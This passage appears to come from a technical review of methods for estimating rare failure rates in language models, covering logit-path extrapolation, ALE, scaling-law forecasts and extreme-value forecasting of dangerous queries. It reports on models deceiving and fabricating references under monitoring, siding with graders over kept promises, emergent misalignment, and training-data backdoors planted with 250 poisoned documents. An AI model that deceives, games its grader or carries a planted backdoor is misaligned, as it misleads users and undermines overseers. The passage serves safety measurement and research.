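Another approach, logit-path extrapolation, estimates a model's failure rate from altered versions that fail more often. The tester blends the model's token scores with those of a less safe variant in different proportions, producing a series of intermediate models. The tester then counts failures in the intermediate models that fail often, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate, and extends the line to the original model.

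The method's inventors tested it on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and a version with its tendency to refuse removed. They measured how well it distinguished harmful requests that the model answers at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never answers. It matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer completions. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, but not how accurate its estimated rates are.

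Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, test a similar method against measured rates. They start with a model M and a version N that has had further training to make a failure rarer. For each possible next token u, they define a family of models by

log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α · [log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)] − log Z_α

where Z_α makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives N, and setting it to 0 gives M. Positive values go beyond M, away from the safety training. In their main example, the safe behaviour is to compare two secret codes with a function whose running time reveals nothing about them. The failure is to use an ordinary equality test, which can leak information. Two thousand completions from M or N typically contain no failures, but at α = 4.5 there were 124 in 1,024.

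ALE needs judged completions at only one value of α. It chooses that value by measuring how far the altered models' outputs diverge from M's, which requires no judging. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing completions, so the slope of its logarithm is the average rate at which the sampled failures' log-probabilities change with α. This can be calculated from the token probabilities of M and N. If 12% of completions fail at α = 4.5 and the slope is 2, the estimate for M is 0.12 × e⁻⁹, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. If the slope is 2.2, the estimate falls to 6 × 10⁻⁶, so a small error in the slope can change the estimate greatly when extrapolating over a long distance in α.

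No theorem guarantees that the line is straight. After the same preceding text, the log-odds between two tokens do change exactly linearly with α. The failure rate, however, adds up many completions that can respond differently. Reichherzer and colleagues treat the straight section as an empirical finding and derive a formula for its curvature:

curvature = Var(G) − average of V

Both terms are computed over failing completions. G is the slope for a single completion. V measures how much log p_M − log p_N varies among the possible next tokens, summed over all steps. The line is straight only where the two terms nearly cancel or are both small.

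The failure-rate curve flattens near the top because a failure rate can't exceed 100%. If the tester measures there, the slope is too shallow and the extrapolated rate is too high. In one experiment with 35 targets, 29 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count when measured two units of α below the chosen point, but only six were when measured one unit above it.

The line can also bend at low α if the model can fail in several ways. Suppose the original model produces one kind of failure with probability 10⁻⁷ and another with probability 10⁻⁵. Amplification multiplies the first probability by e³ for each unit of α and leaves the second unchanged. At α = 4, the first kind has a probability of 1.6% and almost completely determines the slope. Extending the line from there to α = 0 gives a total failure probability of 10⁻⁷, which is about 100 times too low.

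If the curvature is at most C along a distance Δ, it can change the logarithm of the estimate by up to CΔ²/2. Even a slight curvature of 0.1 can therefore change the estimate by a factor of up to 2.8 over a distance of 4.5. ALE can estimate the curvature where it samples, but not along the rest of the path.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 ALE estimates with direct counts of at least five failures, for probabilities down to a few times 10⁻⁵, and 37 were within a factor of three. The median error was a factor of 1.36 for short expressions and 1.39 for whole functions. They also tried logit-path extrapolation on 32 of the targets with the same number of judged completions, and its median error was a factor of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for ALE. The 41 targets exclude one pair of models on which ALE would have been about 11 and 71 times too high. ALE now gives no estimate when more than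 half of the amplified completions fail, as they did for this pair, but Reichherzer and colleagues added that rule after seeing the pair's direct counts.

The same completions can also be reweighted by importance sampling, which makes it possible to see what happens when amplification misses a way of failing. Coverage here is the share of failures in the direct count whose program also appears among the amplified failures. Some of the results for whole functions were:

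| Coverage | Direct count | Extrapolation ÷ direct count | Importance sampling ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 7.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.21 | 0.94 |

In the first row, the importance sampling estimate is about 77 times too low, yet its 95% interval runs only from 0.008 to 0.02 times the direct count. The variance formula shows that such an underestimate, with a misleadingly narrow interval, can occur. In the second row, the estimate is too high because the sample happened to include one rare failure with a huge weight. Coverage is unknown in a real audit because calculating it requires the failures from the direct count.

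The second and third rows come from the same task, converting a file from one format to another, and show that the way a model fails can change. Safety training taught the model to load the file with a safe function, so amplification presumably brings back mainly the unsafe one. But in every failure counted directly for these rows, the model used the safe function and then failed to handle an error. Extrapolation was nearly right for one version of the model and about eight times too low for a version with slightly more training. The nearly right estimate may be partly luck, since extrapolation was presumably measuring mostly a different kind of failure.

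All of these results come from Qwen3-8B, so they don't show whether ALE's errors change with model size.

### The same method on small and large models

Iterative Unalignment provides the clearest comparison, because it covers events of similar rarity on two models. The table shows how many completions of ten tokens each method needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten:

| Event | Method | GPT-2 Small (120 million parameters) | Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters) |
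|---|---|---|---|
| A given token appears (10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷) | Iterative Unalignment | 349 | 1,445 |
| A given token appears (10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷) | Direct sampling | 87 million | 135 million |
| Profanity score above 0.999 (6 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵) | Iterative Unalignment | 64 | 384 |
| Profanity score above 0.999 (6 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵) | Direct sampling | 34,858 | 47,311 |

Estimates for the larger model required four to six times as many completions. Its events were slightly rarer, but that explains only a small part of the difference. With 128 completions per estimate, errors in the token test were also larger on Gemma-2 at every level of rarity. After training, the method was still far more efficient than direct sampling. A simpler variant, which only adds a fixed adjustment to each token's score, did worse, and in the profanity test on Gemma-2 it needed more completions than direct sampling when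 the accuracy requirement was strict.

Size may not be the cause. The two models come from different developers, and Gemma-2 was trained to follow instructions. The prompts and target tokens also differ. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* suggests that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary (256,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000) may be partly responsible. With one model at each size, the data can't separate these explanations.

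Liu and colleagues tested Weighted Ensemble and importance sampling with a steered model on TinyStories-33M and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the average estimate and the standard deviation of single estimates, both divided by the reference. For TinyStories, the Weighted Ensemble result is from the grouping with the most accurate average.

| Model and event | Reference | Weighted Ensemble | Steered importance sampling |
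|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M, toxic story | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 ± 1.67 | 1.35 ± 3.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, disinformation | 2.59 × 10⁻² | 0.86 ± 0.20 | 0.69 ± 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hate or harassment | 3.79 × 10⁻² | 0.84 ± 0.20 | 0.56 ± 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, illegal goods | 2.50 × 10⁻³ | 1.26 ± 0.27 | 2.29 ± 0.52 |

Both methods' estimates vary much less on the larger model, but the events there are 200 to 3,000 times more common. Direct sampling with the same 1,024 completions would have standard deviations of about 0.19, 0.16 and 0.62 on the three Llama events. Weighted Ensemble therefore had no advantage over direct sampling on the first two. It did better on the third, but the size of that advantage is very uncertain because there were only five runs per event.

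The steered model's errors on Llama are harder to attribute to chance. Its average estimate is 31% too low for disinformation and 44% too low for hate or harassment, with standard errors of about 11% and 9%. Even an unbiased estimator can give averages this low if its proposal rarely produces some of the common failures. For illegal goods, the estimate is more than twice the reference, and its effective sample size is 1, so a single completion had nearly all the weight.

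Angell and colleagues found general agreement when they applied the same method to the same Llama model, with a similar number of completions and harmful requests from the same collection. The discrepancy could come from which requests each team chose or how each tuned the proposal. If so, the pattern of errors can vary as much between two applications of one method to one model as between models.

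Angell and colleagues tested five models, ranging from one billion parameters to Phi-4's 14 billion. They plot results for individual requests as well as overall errors for each model, including the average log-ratio between estimates and reference and the mean squared error. However, the models are hard to compare because they leave out requests with no observed failures, which excludes more of the rare failures of safer models. About 311 of the 313 requests remain for Llama-3.2-1B, but only about 85 for Phi-4 and 56 for Olmo-3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

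The methods also differ in how rare an event their references can confirm:

| Method | Largest model with a test | Lowest probability the reference can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Steered importance sampling | Phi-4 (14 billion) | 10⁻⁴ |
| Weighted Ensemble | Llama-3.1-8B | 10⁻⁴ |
| Logit-path extrapolation and ALE | Qwen3-8B | A few times 10⁻⁵ |
| Iterative Unalignment | Gemma-2 (2.6 billion) | 10⁻⁹ |
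| Tilted Markov chains | GPT-2 Small (120 million) | 10⁻⁸, though the method found nothing below about 10⁻⁵ |

The reference values near 10⁻⁹ exist only because the events are single tokens, whose probabilities the model provides at every step. The model does not directly provide the probability of a judge's verdict on a whole answer. For a harmful answer with a probability of 10⁻⁷ on an eight-billion-parameter model, each of these methods can produce an estimate, but no one has measured the error of any of them.

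## How failure rates themselves change with model size

A small model's failure rate, even if measured exactly, can predict a large model's only if the rate changes with size in a regular way. Researchers have looked for such regularities mainly in success rates, because developers want to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it.

### Forecasts of small success rates

An early forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted how often it would solve problems from HumanEval, a collection of Python programming tasks. The forecast used only models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The fitted law was

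−(average log pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

where C is the training compute, the average is over problems, and α and k are positive constants.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI fitted the law only to problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts, because "very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate".

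Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured some of these low rates by sampling much more. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer a problem until r of its answers are correct, where r is as low as one or two. The estimated success rate is r/K, where K is the number of attempts. With a limit of about 100,000 attempts, the method can detect success rates of around 10⁻⁵. Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted the law

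success rate = exp(−c · N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters. They then predicted the results of a model with 2.4 billion parameters, using either one fit to the average over all problems or a separate fit for each problem:

| Task | Measured rate | Error with one fit | Error with separate fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and other text | 4.28% | +21% | +3% |
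| Date Understanding | 0.35% | +9% | +2% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

The 0.05% error that Hu and colleagues highlight is the best of eight results. The predictions are good, but they extend only to a model 1.6 times as large as the largest one in the fit.

The estimated rates are biased upwards. If the true success rate is one in 1,000 and sampling stops at the first correct answer, after K attempts, the estimate 1/K averages about seven in 1,000, because a few early successes produce very high values. Stopping at the second correct answer reduces the average estimate to about twice the true rate. The bias partly cancels when the prediction and the result come from the same procedure, but it would matter to anyone who needed the rate itself. If sampling stops at the r-th correct answer, with r at least two, (r − 1)/(K − 1) is an unbiased estimate.

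The law failed on eight tasks in which the model must learn an unusual pattern from four examples. On five of them, the success rate accelerated with model size in a way the formula doesn't allow. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts, which left gaps in the curve. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may have several internal mechanisms for solving a task, and that one that contributes almost nothing in small models can become the main one in larger models. They could fit a curve to these tasks afterwards but did not try to predict the results.

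### How far the forecasts reach

Later work tested how far such laws can be extended. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They added a constant E to OpenAI's formula:

−log(pass rate) = E + A / C^α

They then used models with less compute to predict how the model with the most compute would perform on school mathematics problems. For a single attempt per problem, the predictions were reliable only if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. Even then, the predicted logarithm of the pass rate was off by about 10%, which is a factor of two for a rate of 10⁻³ and four for a rate of 10⁻⁶.

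OpenAI's forecast covered a larger gap, a thousandfold, but OpenAI had designed its training methods to behave predictably across scales. The constants in these laws also depend on how the models were trained. For a single attempt, the fit to Pythia gives an E of about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above roughly 14%. GPT-4 scored 92% on the same benchmark, although OpenAI had included some problems from the benchmark's training set in GPT-4's training data.

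Other tests give mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes how to avoid some of this irregularity by predicting performance from a model's average error on ordinary text instead of its size. Models with the same average error tend to have the same capabilities.

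That may help with capabilities, but a failure that occurs once in a million answers barely changes an average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can improve smoothly on average and still fail catastrophically in rare cases.

Extrapolation works for some safety measurements. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) studied probes, small classifiers that detect harmful content from a model's activations. The lowest error these probes can reach falls as a power of model size. Fits to the smallest models in a family predicted the error for the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. That is precise enough to help choose a probe, but not to predict a failure rate of one in a million, which is 20,000 times smaller than 0.02.

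### Why failures may follow a different law

If the success rate follows exp(−c · N^(−α)), the failure rate is close to c · N^(−α) once failures are rare, so ordinary mistakes would become predictably rarer as models grow. However, a small error in the predicted success rate can be a large relative error in the failure rate. If the predicted success rate is 99.9% and the true one is 99%, the success forecast is off by less than 1%, but the true failure rate is ten times the predicted one. The forecast for GPT-4 missed mainly on the easiest problems, where failures are presumably rarest.

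Harmful behaviour also differs from ordinary mistakes because it can require skill. A small model may never write working malware simply because it can't. As models grow, they become more able to write it, while safety training makes them less likely to try. The failure rate depends on both, so it could rise over one range of sizes and fall over another.

A failure can also happen in several ways that respond differently to size. Suppose one kind becomes ten times rarer with every hundredfold increase in parameters, while another becomes ten times more common:

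| Parameters | First kind | Second kind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 billion | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 trillion | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

A line through the first two totals predicts a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the largest model, about nine times too low. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) proves more generally that if a quantity is a sum of different power laws with positive coefficients, a single power law fitted to small models always underestimates it for larger ones. The theorem doesn't apply to failures that level off or disappear as models grow. For those, the fit may predict too high a rate.

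### Rates that rise, fall and reverse

As models in one family get larger, some failures can become more common while others become less common. Canale tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, before any corrective training. The largest model agreed with a user's stated view 96% of the time, compared with 61% for the smallest. The share of false answers on a truthfulness test fell from 53% to 12%. On questions about matters such as seeking power or resisting correction, the share of risky answers stayed between 37% and 48%. The tests used two-choice questions, and the 2,000 items about agreeing with users come from only 55 underlying questions, so the exact figures may not hold for open-ended answers.

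A trend can also reverse. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse, identified eleven such tasks using models of up to 280 billion parameters. Wei, Kim and Tay (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested them on models of up to 540 billion parameters with five times as much training compute. Performance still declined with size on four tasks, but it fell and then recovered on six and improved with size on one. Extending the original trend would therefore have wrongly predicted a decline on seven of the eleven tasks.

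Performance that improves with model size and then worsens is more worrying for safety than the reverse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports this pattern on a test of prompt injection, in which text supplied as data contains instructions that the model should ignore. Results from the small models alone would have suggested that the problem shrinks as models grow.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models as text classifiers. To attack them, they used a gradient-based search to choose a few tokens to add to each input to cause a wrong answer. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, and less than 20% of the time against the largest, with about 12 billion. On spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one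 with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

The trend was more regular for safety-trained Qwen2.5 models. From 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, larger models were consistently harder to trick into answering harmful requests. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from the same amount of safety training. In either case, as with red-teaming, attack success rates don't measure how often models fail on ordinary inputs.

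Small commercial models can also be less safe than larger versions. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests whether models take harmful actions on their own initiative while working as agents. The rate was 18.5% for GPT-5.4 nano, 14.3% for GPT-5.4 mini and 12.5% for the full GPT-5.4. OpenAI may have trained the three differently, so size isn't necessarily the cause. As in the other studies, these failures are common enough to count directly, so the trend is weak evidence about how a failure with a rate of 10⁻⁷ would change with size.

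### A planted failure that does not fade with size

An attacker who adds documents to a model's training data can create a backdoor, a failure that occurs only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models are safer because their larger training sets dilute the attacker's documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after the trigger.

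The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a different backdoor.

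The failure rate after a backdoor trigger is about the same in small and large models, which is the simplest kind of trend to extrapolate. But this holds only if both models see the same number of poisoned documents. Suppose a developer trains a large model on data that contains 250 poisoned documents, and trains a model a twentieth of the size on a random twentieth of that data. The small model would see only about 12 of them, too few to create the backdoor, so it would show no sign of the large model's failure.

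### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Two models with the same failure rate can fail in different ways, and this too can change with size. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask a model the same question at least 30 times and divide its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues use bias and variance to describe a model's behaviour rather than an estimator's errors. A model has high bias if it keeps giving the same wrong answer, and high variance if its answers differ from one attempt to the next. They call the share of the total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

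For a failure that either happens or doesn't, this can be worked out exactly using squared error. If the model fails on prompt i with probability pᵢ, the average error is pᵢ, which consists of a bias term pᵢ² and a variance term pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Over all prompts,

error-incoherence = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ pᵢ

In the earlier example, two models both fail at a rate of 10⁻⁶. The error-incoherence is 0.999999 for the model that has the same tiny chance of failing on every prompt, and 0 for the model that always fails on a few prompts. Only the second model's failures show up at temperature 0.

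Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions, which they grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a simpler experiment, they trained transformers to imitate an algorithm that searches for the minimum of a function. As the transformers got larger, bias (consistent error) fell much faster than variance (inconsistent error).

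If rare failures follow the pattern seen on the hardest questions, tests that run each prompt once at temperature 0 would miss a growing share of failures as models get larger. Nobody has shown that rare failures follow this pattern, and thirty attempts per question are far too few to test this. Hägele and colleagues also expect bias to dominate if the training objective is wrong, since a capable model would then learn to pursue the wrong goal consistently.

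### Training can move a rate while size stays fixed

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that a grader scores highly, can produce such an objective. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied checkpoints (saved versions) from one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They gave each checkpoint further training on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The test then forced the model to choose between finishing a task and keeping an explicit promise. The promise was broken at these rates:

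| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Further training more than doubled one rate and cut the other by more than half, although the model's size stayed the same. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, so the rates are not those of o3 in ordinary use. The direction of the change agrees with a separate comparison on 14 coding tests, in which the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

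The effect of training can depend on model size. Fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code sometimes makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 13 models and found that larger ones were affected more, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. Models above 200 billion parameters accounted for most of this relationship, while Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed. Someone who tested only small models could have concluded that the training was harmless.

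*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) found a similar pattern when Qwen3 models were repeatedly trained on their own outputs. Smaller models complied with harmful requests more often before this training, but the increase it caused grew steadily with model size, up to 32 billion parameters.

Even the direction of the size effect can depend on the training task. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained 11 models on tasks that let them exploit users. In simulated therapy conversations, larger models were less prone to harmful exploitation, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. Larger models were more prone to it when the task was to advise users on actions (+0.81) or answer political questions (+0.72).

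The effect of corrective training also varies with model size. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning sharply increased harmfulness at every size tested. Retraining partly or fully reversed the increase, but the models labelled mini and nano did not fully recover.

Canale counted how many training examples were needed to bring several kinds of failure below a fixed rate. Larger models needed fewer examples to correct false answers and risky dispositions. For excessive agreement with users, the first run on the 72-billion-parameter model reached the target only at the largest amount of training, which looked like a sharp rise in difficulty. Two more runs reached it after 128 to 256 examples, about as many as the next smaller models needed, so a single run at each size can suggest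 a trend that is only chance variation in training.

### Extrapolating from three sizes

Suppose researchers measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ in a model with 10 million parameters, 5 × 10⁻⁶ in one with 100 million, and 10⁻⁶ in one with a billion. They want to predict the rate at 100 billion parameters, a hundred times the size of their largest model.

A least-squares fit of the logarithm of the failure rate against the logarithm of the number of parameters gives a straight line with a slope of −0.5, so the rate falls by a factor of about 3.2 for every tenfold increase in size. Extending the line to 100 billion parameters gives a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

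The points miss the line by 0.07, 0.13 and 0.07 powers of ten, which looks like a good fit. But a straight line has two adjustable constants, so three points leave only one independent piece of information about the scatter. The estimated scatter is s = 0.16 powers of ten. For m evenly spaced sizes that span R powers of ten, Canale gives a formula for the uncertainty of the slope, which in base-10 units is

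slope ± t · s / √S, with S = R² · m(m + 1) / [12(m − 1)]

Here m = 3 and R = 2, so S = 2. The multiplier t for a 95% interval is 12.7 because the scatter is poorly known. The resulting interval for the slope runs from −1.96 to +0.96, so the data don't establish whether the rate rises or falls with size.

The uncertainty grows with distance because the line pivots around the middle of the data. The target is 1,000 times as large as the middle model, or d = 3 powers of ten away, so an error of 0.1 in the slope changes the prediction by a factor of 10^(0.1 × 3), or about two. Including the scatter of the new model, the prediction in powers of ten has an uncertainty of

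± t · s · √(1 + 1/m + d²/S)

The results for three versions of the experiment are:

| Data | 95% range of the slope | 95% range of the rate at 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Three sizes, scatter estimated from the fit | −1.96 to +0.96 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² to 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| Three sizes, scatter of 0.16 already known | −0.73 to −0.27 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Seven sizes over the same range, same estimated scatter | −0.74 to −0.26 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

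A prediction from only three model sizes is nearly worthless. With seven sizes, or enough repeated training runs to establish the scatter, the uncertainty narrows to a factor of six or seven in either direction. Most of the published comparisons that Canale reviewed use two to five sizes from one family.

A scatter of 0.16 powers of ten is also optimistic for rare failures. Counting error alone would produce a scatter of about 0.14 if the researchers counted ten failures at each size, and at a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, each count would take ten million runs. If they used an activation-based estimator instead, its error could vary by 0.6 powers of ten, even in the best settings of the small-transformer benchmark. If those errors were independent between models, the prediction from three sizes would be uncertain by a factor of about 700 in either direction, even with the scatter known in advance.

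These ranges all assume that the line stays straight. If training data grows in proportion to parameters, a model 100 times larger uses 10,000 times as much compute, far beyond the hundredfold gap over which Schaeffer and colleagues found predictions reliable. A reversal like the one for prompt injection, or a change in post-training, could put the true rate outside even the widest sensible interval, and measurements of the three small models would not reveal it.

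## From a tested model to a deployed one

A developer who tests the large model itself doesn't need to extrapolate over model size, but still has to estimate the number of failures in use from the failure rate in a test. If n queries fail with average probability p, the expected number of failures is np. If the failures are also independent, the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−np). A one-in-a-million failure therefore has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a million queries, and is almost certain to occur in ten million.

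### When a few queries cause most of the failures

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies this arithmetic. The method runs each prompt many times, treats the runs as independent trials, and uses the share that fail to project failures over a larger number of runs. The main comparison uses about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 categories of a safety benchmark. Some models had similar scores when each prompt ran three times at temperature 0, but substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling. Broadwater counts gibberish as a failure, so these rates include more than harmful outputs. He warns that repeated outputs may be correlated, which would make the results less certain than the formulas imply.

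Running the same prompts many times gives a precise failure rate for those prompts, but it can't show whether they represent what users will type. Suppose one query in 10,000 makes a model fail half the time, and every other query makes it fail once in ten million runs. The average failure rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, so a million queries produce about 50 failures. A test with 1,000 random queries has a 90% chance of including none of the dangerous ones. If it includes none, repeating the queries will only bring the measured rate closer to 10⁻⁷, which predicts 0.1 failures in a million queries instead of 50.

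### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the most dangerous queries in a test to estimate how dangerous the unseen ones are. They define a query's elicitation probability p as the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with p = 10⁻⁶ would almost always look safe in an ordinary test, but it is still more dangerous than one with p = 10⁻¹². They convert each p into a score

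ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and look at the highest scores. Extreme-value theory shows that the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three shapes for a wide range of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution. In that case, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line in the tail. If one query in n scores at least ψ, then

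ln(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger n. They justify the Gumbel shape by a loose analogy with scaling laws for training, so the main support for it is that the forecasts work.

For example, suppose a tester measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 random queries. The highest is 10⁻⁴, the tenth-highest is 10⁻⁶, and the eight in between fall on the same line. The tenth-highest is the cutoff for the top one in 100, so n = 100 and ψ = −2.626. For the highest, n = 1,000 and ψ = −2.220. Solving the two equations gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For 100,000 queries, the line gives ψ = −1.41, or an elicitation probability of 1.7%.

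The exponent shrinks from −6 to −4 when n grows tenfold, so each further tenfold increase also multiplies it by two thirds. The last column of the table shows the results if the top query in the test has a probability of 10⁻³ instead and the other nine are unchanged.

| Number of queries | Forecast for the most dangerous query | Forecast if the top test query is at 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 2.2% |
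| 100,000 | 1.7% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 37% |

A single query can change the forecast about tenfold, so Jones and colleagues caution that the results depend on the particular test set. An error in measuring that query's probability would have the same effect. If a tester used an estimator whose errors vary by a factor of ten or more between events, many of the ten highest estimates could rank that high only because they were overestimates.

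In the same example, multiplying the average elicitation probability of the 1,000 test queries, about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, by 100,000 gives about 0.017 expected failures. Adding up the probabilities that the line predicts for all 100,000 queries gives about 0.1, six times as many. About nine tenths of that total comes from the most dangerous queries, which make up fewer than one in 1,000 queries, so a test of 1,000 would contain about one of them at most.

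### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to make each forecast, then compared it with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, the behaviour was producing one specific harmful sentence, whose probability they could calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. The table compares the average error of their forecasts, in powers of ten, with that of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

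| Forecast quantity | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the most dangerous query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but the typical forecast was closer. For the most dangerous query, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have missed by more than a factor of 100 on average. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve's. Forecasts extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

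The method did better in a smaller test in which any answer containing a key term counted as harmful. Jones and colleagues measured each elicitation probability by sampling 100 to 500 answers, and the average error was 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of 1.5. But with so few samples, they couldn't measure probabilities far below 1%, so the test covered much more common failures.

All of these forecasts extrapolate from a small number of queries to a larger number on the same model. Jones and colleagues tested several Claude models but measured each one separately, and their method doesn't predict a larger model's line from a smaller model's. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. The largest extrapolation they tested was about a thousandfold, for the most dangerous query. They expect the line to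 extend to billions of queries, but checking that directly would be too expensive.

In the worked example, 100,000 ordinary queries have about a 10% chance of producing at least one failure. An attacker who finds the most dangerous of those queries and sends it 100 times has about an 80% chance of causing a failure.

### Rates in system cards

Developers often publish failure rates in a system card, a safety report that accompanies a new model. In the card for its o1 model, OpenAI (2024) reports that a monitor flagged 180 of 102,443 answers as deceptive, or 0.17%. Sampling error is small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.15% to 0.20%. But the rate in real use may differ, because the prompts were synthetic and the answers came from an earlier version, o1-preview.

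The monitor was another model, GPT-4o, which was right on 92% of a small set of test examples. If it had wrongly flagged 8% of honest answers, it would have flagged about 8,000 here, so its false-positive rate on ordinary prompts must be far lower. But we can't tell from the count how many deceptive answers it missed. The rate also depends on what counts as deception. In 91 of the flagged cases, the model withheld information because of a policy it had made up, and in 43 it knowingly invented information, such as references. The other 46 were relatively harmless. The rate is 0.04% if we count only the cases where the model knowingly invented information.

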